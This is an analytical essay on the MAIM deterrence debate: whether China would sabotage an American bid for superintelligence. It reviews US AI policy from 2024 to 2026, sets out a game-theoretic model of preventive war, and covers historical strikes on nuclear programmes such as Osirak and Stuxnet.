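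A failed attempt could also warn the Americans, who might fix the weakness, move the work or retaliate. An early intrusion might instead make later ones easier by showing China how the project operates. Repeated attempts also take time. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to reach superintelligence, while David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could take only days to weeks, in which case China might not get a second attempt.

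A government is also less likely to attempt sabotage if it expects the attempt to fail or to bring severe retaliation. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China may hold back if it expects the United States to escalate strongly.

Oscar Delaney, who co-wrote Wildeford's article, also offers real estimates for a slightly different chain. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent.

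Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance of a delay of at least six months, but by his own definitions such a delay needs only the first two steps, which gives 42 percent. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that the United States gives up the race. These are one analyst's guesses, but they illustrate a general weakness of long arguments. Delaney thinks every step is more likely than not, and the conclusion is still probably false.

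### What the builder stands to lose

A state that expects sabotage still has to compare a failed project with no project. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that halts its AI programme loses essentially as much as one whose rivals destroy its programme, because both end up without one. If they are right, the 0.45 chance of successful sabotage gives the United States little reason not to try, since it would risk money and time for a 0.44 chance of gaining a monopoly.

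The deterrent would then have to come from other dangers, mainly war and loss of control. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined builder. Hardening a project uses up resources that would otherwise go to research, and a government that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. They also doubt that any state would press on whatever the consequences once it expected a strong response. Their reply is a good reason to expect a slower bid. But if Rehman and colleagues are right about how much a state would lose by halting, the claim that a bid defeats itself is weaker than the claim that it ends in escalation.

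### A prediction and a piece of advice

The conclusion can mean that China will attack an American project, or that the United States should not provoke China by starting one. Wildeford complains that Hendrycks and colleagues do not clearly separate these claims. A commenter who writes as one of the authors concedes that this "could have been clearer in the paper". In their TIME article, Hendrycks and colleagues say they expect MAIM to become the default and describe what the United States must do "for this to work".

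Even if a bid for monopoly would invite sabotage, the United States could still be right to make one. Wildeford describes an alternative in which it expects sabotage, hardens its projects and commits in advance to massive retaliation. He calls this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. On the other hand, the advice against a bid could be right even if sabotage is unlikely, because a 25 percent chance of a confrontation between nuclear powers may be reason enough not to make the bid.

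The prediction would also be hard to check. If the United States held back for fear of sabotage, no attack would occur, and the result would look the same as if China had never intended to act.

Hendrycks and colleagues want an agreement not to fortify data centres, which makes sense only if a builder could otherwise make sabotage less likely, at some cost. Delaney's policy lists show how much the risk of sabotage depends on policy choices. People who prefer MAIM to an American race could build data centres in remote places, forgo the highest level of cybersecurity and make China more aware of the danger, so that sabotage would be more likely to work and less likely to start a war. People who prefer the race could try to make sabotage fail or seem unnecessary by hardening data centres, training models across many sites and trying to convince China that it would be safe after an American victory.

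Delaney compares three possible futures. Sabotage might lead to nuclear war, or to a joint slowdown followed by a future that the United States and China share. Or China might do nothing, and the United States would race to superintelligence and dominate what came after. The best policy depends on how terrible the war would be, how much extra time would improve the chance of making superintelligence safe, and how much worse a shared future would be than an American one. A person may accept some strikes on data centres to get a long pause if they think safety is nearly impossible without one, but will put avoiding escalation first if they fear nuclear winter above all.

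### Who is the aggressor

Advising the United States not to provoke China treats the American project as the provocation. Rehman and colleagues object instead to the threat of sabotage, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as calling "unilateral and coercive". Mazarr develops the objection in his later essay. He argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes the first strike a standing policy. He and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because neither government could be sure when the other was close to superintelligence.

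Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that each make its own systems harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict. Karl Mueller was one of Mazarr's co-authors on the earlier commentary.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered in September 2025 that the charge "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while a rival that threatens sabotage is trying to keep some balance of power. They think the threat can be proportionate because a successful bid for dominance could remove the nuclear deterrent that prevents a far worse war.

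The word "coercive" does not settle much, because all deterrence is a coercive strategy that combines threats with assurances, according to Perry World House's summary of the economist Thomas Schelling's classic account. MIRI notes that some writers call the deterred party "the aggressor", but that term likewise only labels a role in the theory and does not show that the builder is in the wrong.

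Schelling's point about assurances is more useful. A state that threatens sabotage must also promise its rival safety in return for restraint, and that promise isn't credible if the state is racing for superintelligence itself. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while expanding its own, and that a China worried enough to attack would probably agree to limits on its own AI. A state therefore has a strong claim to self-defence if it accepts the restrictions it enforces, but a weak one if it wants the monopoly itself. This also applies to the United States if it threatens Chinese projects.

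Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change as officials understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Until then, Wildeford observes, governments will regard training an AI model as normal and a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable. Even if China believed it was defending itself, the American public could see an unprovoked attack and want retaliation. If the Chinese government foresaw this, it would be less willing to strike.

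## American dominance language from the 2024 commission to the Genesis Mission

The argument that a monopoly bid invites sabotage applies to the United States only if it makes such a bid. Since 2024, American officials and their advisers have often talked of dominating AI, sometimes in words that a worried rival could easily take for a monopoly bid, but the programmes they have announced are much more modest. The closest thing to a monopoly bid in the public record is an advisory commission's recommendation from November 2024, and President Trump's main AI orders since then have not created the project the commission recommended.

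### What dominance can mean

Dominance can mean market share, with most of the world running on American chips, cloud services and AI models. A rival that falls behind in this sense loses customers and influence over technical standards. Dominance can also mean a scientific and military lead, in which American laboratories discover more and American forces fight better. However large that lead, the rival keeps its nuclear deterrent. A third meaning is monopoly, which would take away the deterrent as well. Hendrycks and colleagues worry mainly about monopoly, and they compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

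These aims can conflict. An American company that sells its best chips abroad gains market share but helps foreign buyers catch up, so a government that wanted a monopoly would have reason to stop the sale. The aims can also overlap, because export revenue pays for data centres that could one day be used to train a superintelligence. The word "dominance" alone is therefore poor evidence of what a government wants. The money and legal authority behind it and an explicit goal of AGI or superintelligence are better evidence.

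| Document | What the United States should dominate | Money and authority | AGI or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order by Trump's allies, July 2024 | Military technology, and AI in general | None, since it was a draft from outside government | Absent from press accounts |
| Commission's first recommendation, November 2024 | AGI | A request to Congress for multiyear contracts and priority over other buyers | AGI |
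| Executive order, January 2025 | AI worldwide | An instruction to write a plan | Neither |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | AI technology and its export markets | Three orders, on exports, data centres and federal purchasing | Not among its stated aims |
| Executive Order 14363, November 2025 | Technology, through science done with AI | Energy Department authority, with no sum | Neither |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | "Super Intelligence", the new official term for AI | A coordinating group with 120 days to write a report | Superintelligence, in name |

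### The commission's call for a Manhattan Project

Trump's allies were already using the Manhattan Project comparison before the 2024 election. In July of that year, the Washington Post reported that they were drafting an order to launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology and to review "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". ITPro Today also ran the article, as *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024). The Benton Institute's summary, *Trump allies draft AI order to launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for defense*, mentions a section called "Make America First in AI" and a plan for "industry-led" agencies that would evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. Several weapons projects combined with lighter rules for companies would amount to a bid for a military lead, which is different from a single project to build AGI.

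In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The request was at the top of the commission's list of 32 recommendations that year, six of them on competition in emerging technology, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Congress created the bipartisan commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects American national security. It can advise Congress but cannot fund programmes or give orders.

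The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. Federal contracts usually depend on annual budgets, so a longer commitment makes it safer for a company to build something expensive. The commission also recommended that the defence secretary give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority ratings for defence orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before all others, so the project would get priority in a shortage of chips or electrical equipment. The commission did not say how much any of this should cost.

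The commission was also unclear about what it wanted to build. It defined AGI as a system at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, then added that it would be better than the best people at every task. An AI that matched people would satisfy the first half of the definition, but the second half is close to superintelligence. A machine that outdid the best human AI researchers could also begin an intelligence recursion, the trigger that MAIM's proponents want to use. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that surpasses anything China has created, which the United States could achieve without building AGI.

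Even on the most ambitious reading, the commission asked for less than the desert compound that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, whose purpose is a strategic monopoly. The commission wanted to pay existing companies, proposed no site, and stated its goal as "U.S. AGI leadership", without claiming that AGI would let the United States neutralize any country's nuclear deterrent. The two plans are more alike in their means. The compound would get its chips under the Defense Production Act, and the DX rating draws on the same law. Hendrycks and colleagues also observe that several of the world's most powerful corporations are already financing "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. The commission's contracts would have helped pay for those projects.

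So the recommendation lacks the purpose that defines a monopoly bid, but the programme would have supplied much of what a bid requires, and a future president could have changed its purpose without rebuilding it.

### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, then a member of the commission and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics looked for evidence of this in the commission's 793-page report and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommended an American race. Critics also found basic mistakes, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

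The report did compare the two countries in general terms. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission as calling them "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one critical technology to another. That comparison covers many technologies, and China could be level in most of them without trying to build AGI.

Critics pointed instead to the Chinese government's 2017 AI development plan, which aimed for world leadership by 2030 and an industry worth one trillion yuan. These goals look more like ordinary industrial targets than a plan for a machine that would transform the balance of power. The critics compared the commission's alarm to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets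 had four and the United States had dozens.

A plan from 2017 is weak evidence about China's intentions in 2024, and a government racing in secret would not announce it. Commissioners receive classified briefings and may have known more than they could publish. Still, they were asking Congress for an emergency programme, so it was up to them to show there was an emergency. If China was not racing, an American project would have started a race, and China would have had a stronger claim to self-defence if it interfered with the project.

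Helberg also told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This is a reason to want AGI first whether or not China or anyone else is trying to build it. Of Helberg's statements, this one comes closest to a case for dominance.

Two other commissioners, Mike Kuiken and Leland Miller, later explained how they see their job in ChinaTalk's podcast *The China Commission's Report*. Kuiken said that people in Congress spend their days on the "alligators closest to the boat", so the commission looks at the horizon or beyond it. This may explain why the commission raised AGI before most of Congress was thinking about it. It does not help much with the question of evidence, because a commission that looks far ahead can still be wrong about what a rival is doing now.

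### Dominance in the orders of 2025

Three days after returning to office in January 2025, Trump signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". "Sustain" implies that the United States was already dominant, so the order was probably not describing a monopoly on something that nobody had built. The order called for a national plan but created no AI project. *AI on the Prize*, a summary by the law firm Brownstein, lists the three officials assigned to write the plan: the science adviser Michael Kratsios, the AI adviser David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who handled national security affairs.

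The White House published "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan" in July 2025. In its opening statement, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Taken literally, this means at least a decisive lead, since no rival could challenge it.

The three orders that came with the plan are less dramatic. Cooper, Klapper and colleagues list them in *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*. One promotes exports of "full-stack" American AI, meaning complete packages from hardware to finished applications. Another makes it easier to build data centres. The last directs federal agencies to buy language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", and has no obvious connection with China. The export order is plainly about market share. New data centres would help with any of the three aims, including monopoly,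 but speeding up construction for private companies does not put the government in charge of what they train.

Congress has also worried about market share, mostly about losing it. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. It found that American businesses already use them widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. The chairmen compared this with the spread of telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was affordable and worked. Removing such technology once it is installed takes years and costs billions of dollars. The chairmen warn of dependence on a Chinese supplier, and their recommendations begin under the heading "Build the American Alternative".

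### The Genesis Mission

Trump himself used the Manhattan Project comparison in Executive Order 14363, which he signed on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), describes a "race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It sets up a programme at the Department of Energy to speed up scientific research with AI. The department is well suited to this because it runs the national laboratories, some of which date from the Manhattan Project, and their supercomputers.

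The energy secretary has to connect those computers with secure cloud services and the government's scientific data in a single system, the American Science and Security Platform. Scientists would train models on the data, AI agents would test hypotheses and automate parts of the research, and robotic laboratories would run experiments. For instance, researchers looking for a substitute for a scarce metal might use a model to rank thousands of possible alloys, have a robotic laboratory make and test the top few, and use the results to improve the next ranking.

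Trump set a series of deadlines, counted from the date of the order:

- 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges
- 90 days to identify the available computers
- 120 days to choose the first data and models
- 240 days to review the robotic laboratories
- 270 days, or about 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge

The challenges have to cover advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. AI research is not on that list, although better chips would help it. The biggest difference from the projects that MAIM's proponents fear is that the Genesis Mission uses AI to study alloys and reactors, not to design better AI. However, the energy secretary reviews the list every year and could add AI research. Some of the platform's tools would be useful for AI research, such as agents that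 automate research and computers for training large models.

Another clause requires the president's science adviser to look for opportunities to collaborate with other countries. That would be out of place in a plan for sole control, although a government seeking such control could still collaborate selectively with allies.

The Genesis Mission differs from the Manhattan Project even more clearly in funding. The Manhattan Project was a huge national expense, while Trump's order includes no dollar figure. In seven places, the order makes some part of the mission depend on funding from Congress. The only cost it assigns is that of its own publication, which the Energy Department must pay. In December 2025 the department announced a little over $320 million for AI in science as part of the mission. Berg and Ho's imagined national AI project would cost more than 700 times as much each year.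 The order also gives the mission no DX rating and no power over private companies' chips, both of which would matter more than money if the country's chip supply ran short.

Trump wrote that the Genesis Mission would further America's "technological dominance and global strategic leadership". Its design is suited to gaining a scientific lead, though some discoveries in materials or nuclear energy could also have military uses.

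### The commission after 2024

The commission soon gave AGI less attention, at least in public. Its next annual report, the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), made 28 recommendations, and all 12 members voted for it. The ten top recommendations include no public proposal for an AGI programme. However, one of the ten, on "advanced technology competition" with China, is in a classified annex, so the commission could have repeated the proposal there.

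The ambitious national goal in the public part is "Quantum First", a plan for the United States to lead in quantum computing by 2030. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) presented it as the report's main message. A powerful quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most digital communication, so the first country to have one might read others' secrets before they could change their systems. The commission warned that being first could have "irreversible strategic consequences", and that the leader in quantum technology and AI would probably gain a lasting advantage in intelligence and targeting. Advocates of an American lead in superintelligence make a similar argument. But reading rivals' messages would not necessarily reveal where their submarines are, so even complete success would fall well short of a strategic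 monopoly.

The commission was also more open about its evidence this time. It wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build a code-breaking quantum computer and is probably hiding its best work, so readers can at least see that this is an assumption. But the assumption is hard to test, because anyone who makes it can explain a lack of evidence as secrecy.

In 2026 the commission wrote mostly about data, factories and chips. The USCC staff paper *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary but argues that China's advantage lies in industrial data. Chinese companies give away capable models that need less computing power to run, Chinese factories use them, and the factories produce data that foreign companies cannot get. Even successful export controls on the chips used for training might not prevent this. In August the commission urged Congress to consider a national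 strategy for data, according to Qazinform's *How China’s data strategy could reshape the AI race*.

The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) followed on 18 November, with Kuiken now vice chair. Its two technology chapters cover data and "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights". Its 30 recommendations mainly concern AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports that the commission also thought China still had far less computing power than the United States, mainly because of American export controls. If that is right, the controls have done more for an American lead than any of the programmes likened to the Manhattan Project.

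### Selling chips and withholding them

Chip policy is a good test of whether Washington wants a monopoly, because a government that did would try hard to keep the best chips away from its main rival. In 2025 the commission suggested moving from a "sell" model to a "rent" model, in which American companies would stop exporting the most powerful chips and instead let foreign customers use them over the internet. Suppliers would check who the customers were, and officials could cut off access.

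Chinese companies had already avoided such checks by renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, including some in Malaysia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop them. Smuggling was another problem. ChinaTechNews' commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion.

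The rule tightened the controls, but the government has not decided how strict it wants to be. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published in December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls vigorously, and predicts something in between. Bargaining makes sense for a government that cares about sales or wants trade concessions, but would be a strange choice if that government believed a few more months of Chinese progress could decide who ruled the world.

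### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that called for American dominance in military AI and an "AI-first" fighting force. He wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Under this plan the Pentagon still has to wait for AI companies to release their models, which it would not have to do if it had its own project to build superintelligence.

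Official language became harder to interpret that autumn. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that on 29 September Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. In his order, he argued that the best current systems had outgrown the old name and asked officials to propose a federal definition of the new one. The Commerce Department adopted the term almost at once, and announced its November rule as one about remote access to "American Super Intelligence" technology, by which it meant data centre chips.

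Before September 2026, an American document that called for leadership in superintelligence would have been strong evidence of a monopoly bid. Now such a document may only be about chatbots or export licences, which probably makes it harder for Chinese analysts to interpret.

On the same day, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It also does not bring the companies' work under government direction, which a national AGI project would have to do.

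The largest American efforts to build superintelligence therefore remain private. Whether the United States is making a monopoly bid depends partly on how much government help it takes to turn a company's project into a state project. Faster permits and a voluntary code of conduct are not enough in the usual sense of a state's attempt. A rival that cared only about the result might consider less help sufficient, since the government could take over a successful project after the company had finished it.

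Trump has also refused to slow AI down. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and, three days later, that he would never "stifle" AI (CBS News, "Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue", September 2026; Associated Press, "Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution", September 2026). He also said he did not want to govern the technology together with Xi Jinping (Cybernews, "Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to ensure America dominates in AI"), although the two governments had just agreed to hold talks about it. These statements rule out shared restraint for the time being. They fit any of the three kinds of dominance, because a president who cared only about exports would have the same reason to refuse a pause.

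On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but it is a committee. Its other leaders are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it will not work as an AI research laboratory. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its members will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Under its charter, the force is to review AI risks and how companies report breaches and other incidents, and to suggest ways to improve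 the federal response without new legal powers.

"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton, who oversees American intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal. He argued that coming second would increase the dangers, particularly from America's adversaries, and that being first would make it easier to deal with them. Aschenbrenner makes a similar case for an American lead in *Situational Awareness*. But Clayton did not say what the United States should be first to build or what it should do to its rivals afterwards, and he has no budget to build it. He has 120 days from the announcement, until about the beginning of February 2027, to recommend what role the federal government should play.

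## Why a rival might strike first, and how often states have

If China concluded that the United States was making a monopoly bid, it would still have to decide that attacking was better than living with the result. Wars destroy things that both sides want, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a Strongland with an 80 percent chance of beating a Weakville. The two could divide whatever they are disputing roughly 80 to 20 and avoid the destruction of a war.

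In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon argued that rational governments may fight because each knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has an incentive to bluff. They may also fight because a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength, which is known as the commitment problem. In a hypothetical dispute, Weakville might accept a 20 percent share today, but that settlement is worth little if it expects Strongland to come back next year with a 99 percent chance of winning. Fearon attributed preventive war to this inability to commit, not to unequal growth alone. According to the LessWrong essay, the commitment problem is the greater danger in a race to superintelligence.

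### When a declining state strikes

Suppose a rising state and a declining state dispute a prize worth 1 to each of them today. Its total future value is δ in today's terms, which can be much larger than 1 because the future contains many years. The rising state would win a war today with probability p and a later war with probability p′. The winner keeps the prize for good. Fighting itself lowers the declining state's payoff by c but, to keep the algebra short, assume it doesn't lower the rising state's.

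If the declining state fights today, it can expect (1 − p)(1 + δ) − c. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole of today's prize, which is worth 1. Later, the rising state could expect a share p′ of the future from a war, so it has no reason to accept less, and the declining state keeps at most δ(1 − p′). It therefore does better to fight today when

(1 − p)(1 + δ) − c > 1 + δ(1 − p′), that is, when δ(p′ − p) > p + c.

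The left side is what the declining state would lose from the shift in power. The right side is the damage from the war plus p, because by fighting the state trades all of today's prize for a 1 − p chance of it.

Let δ = 10, p = 0.5 and p′ = 0.95. Waiting is worth 1.5 to the declining state and fighting is worth 5.5 − c, so it strikes if c is below 4. It would therefore accept losses of more than a third of everything in dispute, which is worth 11. If p′ stayed at 0.5, it would not strike even if war brought no losses. An even split of the prize, now and later, would give the declining state 5.5 without a war, and the rising state would lose nothing by agreeing. But nobody could enforce that split once the rising state had a 95 percent chance of winning.

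Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, in preemptive attacks by a state that gains from moving first, and in conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power. In each case, he argues, a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war. Speed matters because a state in slow decline can take this year's concessions and still fight next year on nearly the same terms. The example has only two dates, so the shift comes all at once, much as it might in an intelligence recursion. If superintelligence arrived in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, China would lose little by waiting at each one.

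Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), add that states often choose whether to become stronger, for instance by building an arsenal. A rational state will not invest if a rival would see the investment and attack to stop it, so there is no war. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what the rising state is doing. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was partly a response to weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. MAIM's proponents hope for the peaceful outcome, in which projects are visible enough for the threat of attack to work. The same theory predicts that poor visibility will sometimes lead to attacks on projects that do not exist.

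### Doubt, retaliation and cheaper attacks

The Chinese government would not know p′. Suppose it gives a probability q to the 0.95 in the example and otherwise expects no change. It then strikes only if c is below 4.5q − 0.5. This limit is 4 when q is 1, 1.75 when q is 0.5, and 0.4 when q is 0.2. If q is below about 0.11, a strike is not worthwhile even when c is zero. A government that expects to learn more while it can still act has a further reason to wait.

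Uncertainty can also make a strike more likely if leaders focus on the worst case. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* is a notice of a RAND paper on how governments might respond to losing the race. It says doubts about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure.

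If the target might respond with nuclear weapons, the attacker's expected loss rises from c, the loss from the attack itself, to c + rN, where r is the probability of nuclear retaliation and N is the damage it would do. With c at 0.5, a leader who thought nuclear retaliation ten times as bad as losing everything in dispute (N = 110) would attack only if r were below about 3 percent. A leader who thought the two equally bad (N = 11) would accept a risk of up to 32 percent. Much of the disagreement over whether China would dare to attack is about how bad nuclear retaliation would be compared with losing the dispute. Chinese leaders who expected their country to survive an American lead would be close to the first case, and leaders who expected the end of its independence would be closer to the second.

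Sabotage short of war lowers c because it can be cheap and bloodless. It also lowers r, because a victim that cannot prove who did it will find retaliation harder to justify. But sabotage usually achieves less than a decisive war. If the future in the example consists of ten equal years, a two-year delay is worth 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 to the declining state. That would not justify an expensive war but could easily justify a computer virus. On this reasoning, we should expect a worried rival to try sabotage much sooner and much more often than war.

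### Attacks on nuclear programmes

No state has yet attacked another's AI project to stop it from reaching superintelligence, so the closest evidence comes from nuclear programmes. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) statistically analysed all the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Such cases were more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged.

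Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 (standard error 1.006) for a violent past. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the association is clearly positive but its strength is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues got the same figures in 2020 by rerunning the original code on the original data, which checks the arithmetic but not the choice of cases.

The study also found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept substantial harm if they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. The targets had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the finding gives defenders of MAIM little evidence about an attack on the United States.

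Fuhrmann's later survey of the cases, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks on non-nuclear states since 1941. Most took place during or just after wars that had other causes. The Allies, for example, attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway because Germany's bomb programme depended on it. British commandos failed to destroy it in 1942, bombers set production back by a few months in 1943, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. Israel carried out the only two surprise attacks in peacetime, on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007.

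All the non-nuclear targets in Fuhrmann's survey were undemocratic. He suggests that states fear democracies less because legislatures and courts restrain their leaders. By that pattern, China would be a more typical target than the United States, though Chinese officials may be less confident than Fuhrmann that Congress would restrain an American president.

The survey includes cases in which the expected consequences did deter an attack. In the 1980s, Indira Gandhi approved a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but her government called off the raid at the last minute. One of its concerns was international condemnation. George W. Bush thought bombing the Syrian reactor would be militarily easy, but he refused Israel's request to do it because he expected "severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor itself, and few leaders objected.

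The cases that bear most directly on the argument are in the table.

| Target | What happened | Could the target have retaliated with nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1960–64 | The United States considered an attack and decided against it | No, though the Soviet Union, its formal ally, could have |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union considered an attack and decided against it | Yes, on a small scale |
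| Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor | No |
| Israel, 1991 | Iraq fired missiles at the Dimona plant during the Gulf War and missed | Yes |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel destroyed a reactor that was not yet running | No |
| Iran, 2009–10 | Malware damaged centrifuges at Natanz | No |
| North Korea, about 2010 | The United States reportedly tried similar malware and failed | Possibly |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | No |

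### China's first bomb

Hendrycks and colleagues cite American thinking about China in the early 1960s as a sign of how far a worried government might go. The prospect of a Chinese nuclear bomb deeply alarmed President Kennedy, and according to Fuhrmann's survey, his options included Taiwanese saboteurs and even tactical nuclear weapons.

William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified documents to reconstruct the American debate over attacking China's nuclear programme in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy had Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, sound out Nikita Khrushchev about acting together against the programme. Khrushchev wasn't interested. The State Department analyst Robert Johnson argued that a few Chinese bombs would not change much, since China would remain far more vulnerable to American weapons than the United States would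 be to Chinese ones. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one the following month.

In the model's terms, Robert Johnson was arguing that p′ was close to p. The advisers also thought c was high, although China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Their information was poor too. American analysts had expected China to use plutonium and were surprised when its first test used enriched uranium, so an attack on the plants they were watching might have left the bomb programme intact.

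This is an awkward precedent for MAIM. The United States had an overwhelming nuclear advantage, a target with no bomb, and a president who took the threat very seriously, yet it did not strike. But the officials who favored restraint argued that China's bomb would not be decisive. They might have chosen differently if they had expected the bomb to cancel the American deterrent, as MAIM's proponents think superintelligence could.

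### Did bombing Osirak slow Iraq?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Iranian aircraft had slightly damaged it the year before. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq would otherwise have built several bombs and used them against Israel.

The reactor never ran again, and Israel's defenders argue that without the raid Iraq might have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that Osirak was poorly suited to making bomb material and that French technicians and international inspectors would have noticed an attempt. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* cites sceptical articles by Dan Reiter and by Richard Betts, whose article is called "The Osirak Fallacy". Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that the raid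 turned a hesitant Iraqi effort into a determined and secret weapons programme.

Both sides could be right. The raid closed one route to a bomb, and it probably made Saddam Hussein keener to find another that Israel could not see. Iraq's later programme employed thousands of people, and the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it. An attack on an American AI project could likewise destroy a data centre and convince the United States that it needed a hidden one.

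### Iran, from malware to bombs

Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet malware in 2010. It had spread to the control systems at Iran's Natanz plant, where it changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing operators normal readings. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged responsibility. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and its enrichment recovered within about a year.

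Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), argued that the Stuxnet operation needed time, intelligence and technical skill that few states have. China has all three. Lindsay also pointed out that the attackers had to keep the damage modest to avoid discovery. Anyone trying to spoil an AI training run without the developer noticing would face the same limit.

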